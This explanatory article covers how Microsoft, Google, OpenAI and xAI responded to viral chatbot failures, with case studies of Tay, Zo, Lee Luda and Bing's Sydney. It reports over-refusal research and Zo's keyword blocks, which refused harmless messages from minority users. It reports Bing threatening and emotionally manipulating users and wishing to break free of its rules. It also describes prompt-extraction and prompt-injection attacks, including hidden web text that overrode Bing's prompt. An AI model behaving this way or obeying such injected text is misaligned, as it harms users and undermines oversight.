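# How AI companies responded to viral chatbot embarrassments

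## What can a company change after its chatbot embarrasses it?

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. Nearly all of today's chatbots run on a large language model, a system trained on an enormous amount of text to predict which words come next. Companies let millions of people type whatever they like and cannot check the answers before users see them, so some bad answers always get out. Most go unnoticed, but a failure becomes a viral embarrassment when a company's own product says or shows something offensive or absurd and screenshots of it spread.

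A company often has to respond publicly to a viral failure before it knows how common the fault is. A screenshot of a bad answer doesn't show how often the chatbot gives such answers, and it rarely includes the earlier messages someone used to steer the conversation. Some users deliberately try to get embarrassing answers. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, the programmer Willison (2026) describes a popular trick of forcing a model to answer yes or no to a controversial question. In April 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, added an instruction that lets Claude decline to give one-word answers to such questions.

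Between 2016 and 2026, chatbots embarrassed Microsoft, Google, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, which makes Grok). What each company could change, and how fast, depended on the parts that make up a chatbot product.

### The parts of a chatbot system

In an invented case, someone asks an assistant which country has the worst drivers. The assistant replies that it is obviously Belgium, adds a crude joke about Belgians and cites a web forum. By evening, a screenshot of the reply has spread widely online.

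The most fundamental fix is to change the trained model itself. The model can produce the joke because its training text contained many jokes like it. The company could filter those out and train again from the start, which takes months. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates that training runs for the largest language models have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. If that trend continues, they will last about nine months around 2027, and Epoch AI expects still longer runs to make little economic sense. No sensible company would retrain a model over one joke. The change would be hard to undo, since the company would have to train again or return to the older model. It would also leave much of the problem in place, because a model can pick up contempt for Belgians from text that no filter catches. Companies do sometimes trace a fault to the trained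 model. In July 2025, Musk wrote that he had spent hours on Grok's instructions but that the trouble came from the foundation model (Maginative, 2025).

Once the model can predict text, post-training shapes how it behaves with users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first trains the model on examples of ideal answers. It then has the model answer more prompts, scores the answers with several reward signals (correctness, safety and whether users like them), and adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. To prevent jokes like the Belgian one, the company would add examples in which the assistant explains how accident figures vary with roads and distances driven, and give insults low scores.

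The gaps between releases give a rough idea of how long such work takes. OpenAI counted five major updates to its model GPT-4o in about a year, and Claude Opus 4.7 came ten weeks after Claude Opus 4.6. Reversing a change is easier if the company has kept the earlier version. OpenAI fully rolled back GPT-4o in around 24 hours. Post-training does not remove what the model has absorbed, so a user who asks indirectly may still get it to produce the joke. New scores can also change answers that had nothing wrong with them.

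The system prompt is far quicker to change. It consists of instructions, mostly in plain sentences, that the company places before every conversation (Microsoft called it the metaprompt). An engineer can add "Do not rank nationalities or joke about them", and within the hour new conversations will mostly follow it. Deleting a line is just as quick. In February 2025 users spotted an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to xAI's chief engineer in Fortune (2025), an employee had added it and the company removed it at once. Changing the prompt does not change the model, so any product that runs the same model without the new line still produces the joke. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, changes to the prompt in its own apps do not apply to the API, which other firms use to build on Claude.

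Many chatbots also fetch material from a search engine or social network while they answer. The company could drop the forum from the permitted sources, or stop the chatbot from searching when someone asks for an opinion. Either change takes hours or days, and the company can restore the source just as quickly. But the model still tends to repeat what it finds, and other sites carry the same joke. A viral failure can also lead to another, because the chatbot can find and repeat what people post about the first. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname in July 2025, it searched the web and picked up a meme about an earlier outburst by Grok. xAI responded by instructing the model not to trust any outside source on questions about Grok's own identity (Willison, 2025).

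A classifier is a separate model that flags harmful requests or answers so that the system can block them. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), the Bing chatbot could respond to a flag by withholding an answer, changing the subject or sending the user to ordinary search. For the Belgian joke, the company would want a classifier that catches insults against nationalities. If it already has one for hate speech, it can make that one stricter the same day and relax it the next. A new classifier takes longer because it needs labelled examples first. In either case, the model still writes the joke, and the system hides it until somebody finds a wording that the classifier misses.

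Product limits restrict who can get the model's answers, or how many, without changing the answers themselves. A company can cap the length of conversations, reserve a feature for some users or switch it off. After the Belgian joke, it might take the whole assistant down for a weekend. These limits are the fastest kind of change and the easiest to reverse. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* announced a limit of five exchanges per session and 50 per day, effective the same day. The company then raised the limit in steps, reaching 15 and 150 by the time Windows Central published *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*. The underlying fault remains, and users can still encounter it wherever the limit does not apply. When xAI restricted Grok's image generation on the social network X to paying subscribers in January 2026, the separate Grok app still generated images for people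 without a subscription, according to Arab News' *Musk’s AI bot Grok limits image generation on X to paid users* (2026).

The last thing a company can change is its release procedure, the checks that a new version goes through before users get it. These include automatic tests, trials with a small share of users, and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system misbehave. The company could add several hundred questions about nationalities to its tests and make them a launch-blocking evaluation, so that it doesn't release a version that insults Belgians. Whether a test can block a launch matters. Until its own embarrassment in 2025, OpenAI used some of its misbehaviour tests more to track progress than to stop a launch. Such a rule takes little time to write, but it applies only from the next release, so it doesn't fix the version already in use. The company can also drop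 the rule later without anyone outside noticing.

### Overcorrection

Any of these repairs can become an overcorrection, which causes the opposite fault, such as refusing harmless requests. Suppose the company trains its assistant to refuse rude questions about Belgians. The assistant may then also refuse to recommend a Belgian hotel. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) proposes that this happens because the model comes to associate refusal with cues in the wording of the harmful requests, including cues that are harmless in themselves, such as the word "Belgian". Google had a similar problem with its Gemini chatbot's pictures of people. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) wrote that the model came to "overcompensate in some cases, and be over-conservative in others".

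It would be natural to think of excessive refusal as the price of safety. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested that idea on 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They measured two rates:

- The over-refusal rate is P(refusal | harmless request), the share of harmless requests that a model turns down.
- The harmful compliance rate is P(unsafe answer | harmful request), the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer.

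Models that refused more harmless requests were not generally less likely to comply with harmful ones. Across the 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.03. On one benchmark, which included many harmless requests that looked risky, Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of the harmless requests and gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the harmful ones. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.3% of the harmless requests but complied with 29.7% of the harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B kept both rates below 1%, while Airavata-7B refused 40.7% of the harmless requests and complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones. In another test, Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a message that said only that the writer loved their people and was proud to be Jewish.

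A chatbot that refuses more after a scandal is therefore not necessarily safer. The exact figures deserve less weight because many of the models are small and now old, and other language models did the grading. The two graders agreed closely on refusals but much less on what counted as harmful. The problem persists with newer techniques. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) still treats over-refusal as a frequent result of safety training.

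Instructions can overcorrect a chatbot's behavior, just as training can. Anthropic's prompt for Claude Fable 5 discouraged bullet points, and the model began packing terse points into dense paragraphs. In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, Breunig (2026) attributes this partly to the instruction, which Anthropic softened in the next version.

### Patches and lasting changes

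A patch is a quick change around the model, or to one instruction, that leaves training, testing and release procedures as they were. A lasting change is a change to training, testing or release procedure that is still in use in the company's later models or products. Four questions help to tell them apart:

1. Which part of the system did the company change?
2. Was the change still there a year later?
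3. Did it carry over to the next model?
4. Did the failure return?

A company can change its chatbot's prompt or its training, and it may remove a prompt fix once training makes it unnecessary. Breunig (2025) compared two versions of Claude's prompt and found that Anthropic had removed "hot-fixes" for well-known slips, such as miscounting the letters in a word. The new model counted the letters correctly without help, and he concluded that post-training had almost certainly fixed the problem. The same prompt contained a new line against flattery. Breunig read it as a response to OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o about a month earlier, which happened too late for Anthropic to train the new model against flattery.

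A fault can return after a company has fixed it. Early in 2026, Anthropic's prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 included an instruction to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". The instruction was gone from the prompt for Opus 4.7 in April, presumably, Willison thought, because the new model no longer overused them. In September, Breunig found the instruction again in a leaked copy of the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, so whatever had replaced it did not hold in the later model, and the fault came back. Overusing these words is a minor fault, but a serious one could return in the same way.

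Outsiders can answer the four questions only in part, because they mostly see what the company discloses. Anthropic publishes only one version of its main system prompt, which is used in some of the chats that have web search turned off. Willison points out that it leaves out the descriptions of the tools Claude can use. He calls Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes its chat prompts, although xAI had put Grok's on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2025. OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update that caused its trouble, and later said that not announcing it was a mistake.

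Prompts leak, and anyone can notice a paywall or a turn limit, but changes to training data, reward signals and tests stay inside the company. The public record therefore shows patches more readily than deeper repairs, and it includes promises that outsiders cannot check directly. In July 2025, xAI changed Grok 4's prompt within days of reports that the model was looking up Musk's opinions before answering, and said a fix to the underlying model was coming, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). By then xAI had published no system cards, the technical documents in which other companies describe how they trained and tested a model. Without them, the main way to find out whether such a fix arrived is to test the later model.

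### The six main cases

The table below gives the first response in each case. Its times can't be used to rank the companies because they are measured from different starting points. The time for Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter, is measured from when the bot went online, as in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* (2016). The times for Bing and Gemini are also measured from launch. Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to users in February 2023, and OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) dates the turn limit to February 17. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported the pause when Google's feature was about three weeks old.

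The response times for GPT-4o and for Grok's antisemitic posts each start from a faulty update. OpenAI gave the timing of its update in its own account, and xAI gave the timing of its update in a statement that appears in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The response time for Grok's sexualised images runs from the Monday when the European Commission condemned them to the Friday when Nolan (2026) reported the restriction. This understates how long xAI took, because the images were already circulating before the Commission condemned them.

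| Case | Date | Failure | First response | Time to first response | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay (Microsoft) | March 2016 | Racist, sexist and xenophobic tweets | Took the bot offline | Within 24 hours of going online | IBTimes UK |
| Bing's "Sydney" (Microsoft) | February 2023 | Strange and rude answers in long chats | Turn limit | Less than three weeks after launch | OnMSFT |
| Gemini (Google) | February 2024 | Historically inaccurate and offensive pictures of people | Switched off pictures of people | About three weeks after launch | Raghavan; Morris |
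| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | April 2025 | Flattery of users | Changed the system prompt, then began a rollback | Two days after the update reached all users | OpenAI |
| Grok (xAI) | July 2025 | Antisemitic posts and praise of Hitler | Paused Grok's replies on X | About 16 hours after the faulty update | Engadget |
| Grok (xAI) | January 2026 | Sexualised images of real women and children | Limited image generation on X to paying subscribers | Four days after the European Commission's condemnation | Arab News; Nolan |

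## What changed after Microsoft withdrew Tay?

On March 23, 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated how a young American woman writes online. People could talk to it on Twitter and on the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe (Fortune, 2016). Tay soon denied the Holocaust and insulted a well-known female game developer (Ingram, 2016, *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*). Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours and never properly relaunched it. In December the company released another chatbot, Zo, programmed to avoid politics and religion.

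### How users got Tay to misbehave

Microsoft never explained Tay's technology in detail. On Tay's website, quoted in Snopes's *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016), the company said it had built Tay mainly from anonymised public data, along with material by a staff that included improvisational comedians. It also promised that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Tay came before the large language models that run today's chatbots, so there was no system prompt to edit. Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, described Tay from the outside in MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016). He said it recorded what users wrote, cut it up and reassembled the pieces into replies and public tweets, and he thought "learning" was too grand a word for this.

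Tay would also repeat whatever a user wrote after "repeat after me", so anyone could dictate a tweet under Tay's name.

The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) reconstructed Tay's first day from tweets and threads on 4chan, a message board where many users enjoy provoking people. Its author, Russell Thomas, was then a doctoral student in computational social science. A 4chan thread about Tay opened at 11:00, and for almost six hours its readers baited the chatbot more or less at random. They got some laughs, but Thomas found no sign that this changed how Tay talked. At about 16:50, a Twitter user discovered the "repeat after me" command by accident. Five minutes later, someone posted instructions on 4chan, with an example showing that it worked.

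Thomas first wrote that Tay stored the dictated phrases and reused them with other people. He later withdrew this claim because he could not find a case of it. He suspected the command was a hand-written rule left over from early development. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* quotes his later argument that the rule came from ALICE, an open-source library of rules for older chatbots. Thomas had no access to Tay's code and said he might be wrong.

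The command does not explain everything Tay wrote. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* discusses a case where someone simply asked whether the Holocaust had happened, and Tay answered "It was made up" with a clapping emoji. Thomas found a reply that connected the comedian Ricky Gervais with Hitler and totalitarianism. He thought Tay had assembled it from a large stock of text without understanding the words.

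Many accounts still blame Tay's learning. The *Case Studies Page* of a catalogue of attacks on machine-learning systems lists the incident as "Tay Poisoning". Poisoning means corrupting a system by feeding it bad training data. Thomas's evidence suggests that a simpler fault caused at least the worst tweets.

Each possible cause needed a different repair. An engineer could delete a leftover command in minutes. If Tay was learning abuse from conversations, Microsoft would have had to control what it learned. Pandorabots, which runs a platform for building chatbots, had a person approve anything a user taught a chatbot before the chatbot could use it with others. Its chief executive said in Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* that 4chan users had organised attacks on its chatbot Mitsuku and failed. If Tay's answer about the Holocaust came from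 its original stock of text, neither repair would have stopped it. Microsoft would have had to clean that text or check Tay's answers before they were posted.

### Microsoft's explanation

Microsoft's first statement blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", according to NPR's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016). On March 25, Peter Lee, a vice president at Microsoft Research, published a longer apology, *Learning from Tay’s introduction*. He wrote that the idea for Tay came from XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot with some 40 million users in China. The team wanted to know whether a similar chatbot would be as popular in a very different culture.

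Lee wrote that the team had built in "a lot of filtering", run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested Tay. Once comfortable with the results, the team put Tay on Twitter to reach far more people, and expected it to improve with use. A group of users then found a vulnerability. Lee wrote that the team had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". He took full responsibility on Microsoft's behalf and promised to bring Tay back only when the company was confident it could "better anticipate malicious intent".

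Lee did not say what the vulnerability was. He said the stress tests were meant to make conversation with Tay "a positive experience", which suggests that they mostly checked whether well-meaning users enjoyed it, a different task from red teaming. Thomas read Lee as admitting to too little testing against trolls, but argued that a forgotten command is an ordinary software defect, which a routine review of Tay's rules should have caught before anyone thought about trolls.

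Tay had some filtering. Thomas found that it gave a ready-made answer about Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the video game industry. But NPR pointed out that chatbots usually avoid words such as "Hitler" and "genocide", and that Tay apparently had no such safeguard. Both can be true if Microsoft had blocked only a few topics it expected to cause trouble.

On March 30 Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter during a test. Tay tweeted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, then got stuck in a loop and sent the same message several times a second to more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft took it offline again.

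By then outsiders had suggested many fixes. Hammond listed the obvious ones: give Tay a list of terms to avoid, stop it from learning from a single user, keep newly learned material out of its public tweets, or have a person moderate what it wrote. He expected all of them to disappoint because Tay would still not understand what it was saying. He wanted a chatbot that could at least recognise when a user was trying to trick it.

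### Zo and its blocked topics

In its article introducing Zo, Microsoft said it built the chatbot on the technology behind XiaoIce and Rinna, its Japanese chatbot. Zo still learned from conversations, but the company had added "strong checks and balances" to protect it from exploitation. According to BuzzFeed News' *Microsoft's Chatbot Zo Calls the Quran Violent*, Zo used the same core technology as Tay, though Microsoft called Zo's version more evolved.

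Microsoft at first released Tay's successor, Zo, only on Kik. Entrepreneur's *Microsoft's 'Zo' Chatbot Picked Up Some Offensive Habits* attributes this choice to Tay's very public failure on Twitter. In a private chat, a bad answer reaches one person unless that person shares it. Microsoft later relaxed the restriction, and by 2018 Zo was also on Messenger, Skype, GroupMe and Twitter.

The other difference was topic blocking. A Quartz reporter who talked to Zo on and off for more than a year reported that it answered any message containing a flagged term with one of a set of dismissive stock replies, whatever else the message said. If the user kept pressing, Zo left the conversation.

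The reporter's best test compared two messages. When she wrote "I get bullied sometimes", Zo replied sympathetically and asked what had happened. When she wrote that she got bullied sometimes for being Muslim, Zo replied that it had no interest in chatting about religion, or told her to stop talking politics. Only the words "for being Muslim" had been added, so they very probably caused the refusal. The refusal alone would have been much weaker evidence, because Zo might have refused to discuss bullying at all.

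A second comparison gave a similar result. Zo chatted with a user who mentioned having church on Sunday but refused to engage with one who mentioned a bar mitzvah, and Microsoft declined to explain why. The block was therefore applied unevenly across religions. These were one journalist's conversations, and she did not publish a count of how often each reply came up. They show that the block existed, but not how many users ran into it.

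After Tay repeated abuse about Jews and other minorities, Microsoft overcorrected by making Zo, Tay's successor, avoid the words that the abuse contained. But the people being abused need the same words to talk about themselves. A Muslim teenager who wanted to talk about being bullied got a worse answer than other teenagers did. The filter treated her like a troll because it reacted to the words she used, regardless of what she meant.

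The blocking also failed to stop offensive answers. In the summer of 2017 a BuzzFeed News reporter typed the politician Sarah Palin's name, and Zo properly declined to talk politics. Neowin's *Shades of Tay* reproduces the next exchange. The reporter asked what Zo thought about healthcare, and Zo replied, in only its fourth message, that most people practised it peacefully but that the Quran was "very violent". Zo also offered an opinion on Osama bin Laden's capture when the reporter typed only his name.

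Zo's filter probably checked mainly what the user wrote. "Healthcare" looked harmless, so the question reached the underlying system, and nothing blocked the answer. Microsoft said that such replies were rare and that it had seen no coordinated attempt to corrupt Zo. The second point counts against the company's explanation of Tay, because if Zo could insult a religion without a coordinated attack, Microsoft needed to guard against more than such attacks.

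Zo refused harmless messages and still produced offensive ones, much as Airavata-7B did in Al Hasan and Biswas's tests. Hammond had been largely right about the term list.

Both times, Microsoft made changes after a journalist contacted it. It told BuzzFeed News that it had acted to eliminate the behavior and planned to keep Zo running. A year later, soon after Quartz asked for comment, Zo became a little milder. It had previously reacted badly to the words "Iraq" and "Iran", even in a greeting. Now it tried to change the subject when someone mentioned Jews or Arabs, but still eventually left the conversation. The other blocks Quartz had found stayed in place.

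In August 2017, the Chinese company Tencent removed XiaoIce, the model for both chatbots, from its chat app after XiaoIce told users that its "China dream is to go to America". *Uh Oh* (Darrow, 2017) reports the removal under the chatbot's Chinese name, XiaoBing. A filter for racism would not be designed to catch that sentence. What embarrasses a company depends on the country where its chatbot operates, so the company has to write its list of forbidden topics almost from scratch for each one.

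Microsoft blocked Zo from discussing certain topics, mainly to stop it from saying offensive things about groups of people. Zo still said such things within about seven months of its launch. The topic blocking was a stopgap that lasted roughly as long as Zo, which Microsoft closed in stages between March and September 2019.

### Lee Luda, a chatbot that its maker rebuilt

The South Korean company Scatter Lab changed much more after a similar scandal. It launched Lee Luda, a chatbot that played a 20-year-old student, in December 2020 and withdrew it about three weeks later, in January 2021. Luda had insulted lesbians and disabled people, and some of its replies seemed to contain real people's names and addresses. Scatter Lab had built Luda from private messages that people had submitted to another of its apps, which analysed their relationships. In April 2021 South Korea's Personal Information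 Protection Commission found that the company had used about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 people without valid consent and without removing names, phone numbers and addresses. The app's terms had mentioned "developing new services", which the commission considered too vague to cover a chatbot. The commission fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won (about $93,000) and ordered it to correct its practices.

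Scatter Lab said it would discard Luda's message database and the model trained on it. The first Luda had chosen its replies from real messages by young women. When the company fully relaunched Luda in October 2022, a new language model wrote the replies, and a classifier looked for abuse in the context of the conversation instead of only matching words. Scatter Lab had replaced the model and its data, whereas Zo combined filters with technology Microsoft already had. The commission's order explains only part of this difference, because it dealt with personal data and Scatter Lab had to decide for itself what to do about the insults.

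### Did Tay change Microsoft's institutions?

Microsoft closed both Tay and Zo, but the episode could still have had a lasting effect on how the company tests and approves its later products. Microsoft's executives have claimed something like this, in more sweeping terms as the years passed, so this section starts with what people said and did at the time.

In his March 2016 post, Lee promised to fix the specific vulnerability and to learn from the experience, but he announced no new committee, review or test. He argued that nobody can predict every misuse without making mistakes, often in public. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said at an event that month that he wanted technology that gets "the best of humanity, not the worst".

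In 2016 or 2017, Microsoft set up Aether, a committee of experts from across the company that advises on the risks of AI. According to *Aether Committee* on Eric Horvitz's website, Horvitz, a research director at Microsoft, founded it in 2016 with the company's president, Brad Smith. He also calls 2017 its first year, which may be why UC Today's *Microsoft Axed AI Ethics Team* (2023) says it was founded then. The timing fits the idea that Tay prompted the committee, but Horvitz's history of it doesn't mention Tay.

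The committee's early work doesn't look much like a response to Tay either. In 2017 one of its working groups wrote criteria for "sensitive uses" of AI, which had to go through a special review before release. A product qualified if its use or misuse was likely enough to:

- cause someone significant physical or psychological injury;
- seriously harm someone's legal position or life opportunities, such as access to credit, jobs or housing;
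- restrict someone's human rights.

A playful chatbot for teenagers might well have gone unreviewed. Most of the examples concern software that helps decide what happens to people, and Horvitz writes that the reviews led Microsoft to decline or limit work for particular customers. One could argue, though, that racist tweets violate human dignity, which is on the list of rights.

The earliest clear link between Tay and later changes at Microsoft comes from Nadella. At the London launch of his 2017 book, *Hit Refresh*, he said that the episode had "really influenced our design principles" and that Microsoft needed to be able to foresee such attacks (Shepherd, *Tay scandal taught us to take accountability, says Microsoft CEO*). He was talking about design and testing, and did not say that Tay had led to the creation of any particular institution.

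Microsoft gave reasons other than Tay for the bodies it created afterwards. It says it established its AI Red Team in 2018 "as AI systems became more prevalent". Whether or not Tay led to the team, it has been a lasting change. It does the kind of hostile testing that would have helped with Tay, and its founder, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, wrote in SC Media in 2025 that it had tested more than 100 generative AI products.

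Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI sets company-wide rules and now runs the sensitive-uses review. Horvitz dates the office to 2019, while ITPro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* gives 2018 and says Microsoft created it because Aether had only a limited ability to bring about change. Natasha Crampton has led the office since July 2019.

Stronger claims about Tay's influence on Microsoft came later. Green and Lim (2020) wrote in *4 Lessons on Designing Responsible, Ethical Tech* that Microsoft's effort to learn from Tay led to the AI principles it established in 2018. In February 2023, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, called Tay "one of the catalyzing events" for its work on AI safety and ethics, according to *Microsoft is upstaging Google in A.I. now* (Mollman, 2023). That August, CTech's *Bird's eye view* went further, stating that Microsoft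 had established its responsible-AI department as a result of Tay. This was the newspaper's own statement. Sarah Bird, who led the department's engineering side and was interviewed for the article, was quoted calling Tay only "a very important learning experience".

Scott and Bird are imperfect sources on how these bodies began. Scott worked at LinkedIn when Tay failed and became Microsoft's chief technology officer the following year. Bird was at Microsoft in 2016 but spent a year and a half at Facebook between 2017 and 2019, as the bodies were taking shape. Scott also had a reason to tell an encouraging story, since Microsoft had announced its new Bing chatbot three days earlier. In the same interview, he said that the company's work on AI principles had reduced internal resistance to using OpenAI's technology.

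Still, Nadella had said something similar more than five years before the launch of Bing, so the claims were not invented for it. Tay probably gave people inside Microsoft a vivid example to cite when they argued for more testing and oversight. The evidence that the company would not have created Aether, the red team or the Office of Responsible AI without Tay is much weaker. Microsoft was selling more AI every year and had other reasons to want such bodies.

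They faced a public test within days of Scott's interview, when the Bing chatbot began giving users strange and hostile answers. In March 2023 it emerged that Microsoft had dissolved its Ethics and Society team, which identified risks in products that used AI, as part of 10,000 job cuts. Aether and the Office of Responsible AI remained. Microsoft told UC Today that over the previous six years it had increased the number of people in its product teams who made sure it followed its AI principles, but it gave no figures.

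## What did Microsoft change after Bing's "Sydney" conversations?

On February 7, 2023, Microsoft announced a new Bing with a chatbot next to the search box. The chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4, a large language model that OpenAI had not yet released. Only selected testers could use it at first, and within days some of them posted conversations in which it argued with them, threatened them or wrote that it loved them. In some of these it called itself Sydney. On February 17, Microsoft capped conversations at five exchanges. It raised the limit to 30 by June but kept a limit for at least another year. In 2025 and 2026, researchers still found models that tended to drift in long conversations.

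### The conversations

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, had the best-known conversation, a two-hour exchange on the evening of February 14. The Irish Times' *I’m deeply frightened by Bing’s artificial intelligence after testing it. Here’s why* (2023) reprints his column. The chatbot introduced itself as Bing and politely declined to reveal its instructions. Roose then explained Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of the mind that holds hidden desires, and asked the chatbot about its own. It wrote that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be free. When he pressed further, it wrote that it would want to engineer a deadly virus or steal nuclear access codes. A safety filter apparently deleted that message right after it appeared.

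After about an hour, the chatbot told Roose that its real name was Sydney and that it was in love with him. Roose replied that he was happily married, and it told him that he wasn't. He tried to change the subject by asking for help buying a rake. It gave him sensible advice and then went back to asking for his love.

The filter seems to have caught the message about viruses but none of the messages about his marriage. Classifiers are not normally designed to detect declarations of love.

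Other testers got hostile answers without any talk of shadow selves. The Jakarta Post (2023) described screenshots in which the chatbot insisted that the year was still 2022 and told someone who challenged its accuracy that they had "not been a good user". Marvin von Hagen, who had published the chatbot's instructions on Twitter, asked it what it thought of him. It searched the web, found his tweet, called him a potential threat and said its rules were more important than not harming him.

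Sydney was Microsoft's code name for the feature. In the system prompt, Microsoft addressed the model as Sydney and instructed it not to disclose the name. Users got the chatbot to print the prompt within two days of the launch, and Microsoft confirmed that the prompt was genuine.

### Warnings before the launch

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such problems "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Some users had reported them almost three months earlier. *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) links to a thread on Microsoft's own support forum from November 23, 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out. In the thread, a user in India complained that a Bing chatbot was rude and fixated on an imaginary battle between its creator and someone called Sophia. When the user asked how to give feedback, the chatbot replied "I am perfect and superior",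 according to The Star (2023).

Fortune (2023) could not confirm that these replies were real. But a hoax seems unlikely, because they closely resemble what testers saw in February and the user posted them before such replies had been publicized.

The complaint did not reach the people in charge. *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* (Matsakis, 2023) reports that the customer service representative who answered on the forum did not seem to know which product the user meant. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, tweeted that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type", but later conceded that the team's analysis seemed to have overlooked some complaints. Microsoft told Matsakis that it had been testing a chat feature based on earlier models in India since late 2020.

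OpenAI may have given Microsoft a more direct warning. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* relays a report by The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI cautioned Microsoft in early 2023 against putting GPT-4 into Bing without further training. If the report is right, Microsoft knew the model's post-training was incomplete. Incomplete post-training would help explain why Bing's chatbot was so much more quarrelsome than ChatGPT, which also came from OpenAI.

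Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review powerful models before release. Microsoft lists GPT-4 among the models the board reviewed, but Bing still launched with the fault.

### Microsoft's diagnosis

On February 15, the day after Roose's conversation, Microsoft published what it had learned from the first week. It said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive or be provoked into answers outside its "designed tone". It gave two causes:

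1. A very long session can confuse the model about which question it is answering.
2. The model sometimes copies the tone of the person writing to it.

Both explanations fit how language models work. If the text so far contains an hour of intimate confessions, another confession is a likely continuation. Roose similarly suspected that his questions about dark fantasies might have made unhinged answers more likely, or that the model was drawing on science fiction in which an AI seduces a human.

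Microsoft's diagnosis explains Roose's experience better than von Hagen's. Von Hagen had asked a simple question, and the chatbot's hostile answer drew on something it had just found on the web. The diagnosis also doesn't explain why the model turned hostile or lovesick when it became confused, rather than merely dull. The reason is probably its training, which Microsoft's post did not discuss.

At this point Microsoft was considering mild remedies. It thought it might need a tool for restarting a conversation, and it was looking at ways to give users more control over tone. It even thanked testers for their two-hour sessions. In an interview with Roose the same day, Scott said the company might experiment with limiting conversation length. After Roose's column appeared, Microsoft imposed a limit on everyone on Friday, February 17. The company had identified the problem before the column,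 but the publicity may well have hurried it into a stricter remedy.

### How a turn limit works

The cap did not change the model. For each reply, Bing sent the model the user's message, the recent conversation, the system prompt and the top search results, as Microsoft explained that April. The model kept no memory of the conversation between replies, so its earlier messages affected the next reply only because Bing sent them again.

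By the end of Roose's conversation, the model's input probably included many messages in which Sydney said it loved him. Ending the session clears that text, so a cap on exchanges limits how much can build up. Under the first cap, which was five, the model had at most four earlier exchanges in its input. A user could still steer it into a strange conversation in that space, but had much less room to do so.

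The model could still produce the Sydney persona. Cristiano Giardina later made a website called "Bring Sydney Back" with invisible text that overrode Bing's system prompt and brought the persona out. The turn limit did not prevent this, because the hidden text was on a web page and worked without a long conversation.

Microsoft also limited each user to 50 exchanges a day, or ten full sessions. This limited how much any one person could experiment, but it could do little about drift, since every session started with an empty history.

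Microsoft justified the session limit with its own data, which showed that the vast majority of testers found what they wanted within five exchanges and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Those figures leave out conversations between those lengths. Someone working through a programming problem, for example, could easily need eight exchanges.

### How fast Microsoft loosened it

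Microsoft began raising the limit after four days. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* mocked the first increase, which gave users one extra exchange per session. The session limit later slipped from eight back to six, which Parakhin called a "regression", according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft is slowly lifting Bing Chat’s restrictive turn limits* (2023). gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day* described the increase to 20 as a weekend test that Microsoft could reverse. The last increase that spring brought the limit to 30 (Okemwa, 2023, *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*).

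| Date in 2023 | Exchanges per session | Exchanges per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 7 (launch) | No limit | No limit | gHacks |
| February 17 | 5 | 50 | Microsoft |
| February 21 | 6 | 60 | Tom's Hardware |
| February 24 | 6 | 100 | Digital Trends |
| By March 7 | 8, then briefly 6 | 100 | Digital Trends |
| March 8 | 10 | 120 | Digital Trends |
| Between March 8 and June 1 | 15 | 150 | Windows Central |
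| Between March 8 and June 1 | 20 (as a test) | 200 | gHacks |
| June 1 | 30 | 300 | Okemwa |

Microsoft raised both limits sixfold in 104 days, moving faster at the start. It doubled the session limit from 5 to 10 in the first 19 days, then took another 85 days to triple it to 30.

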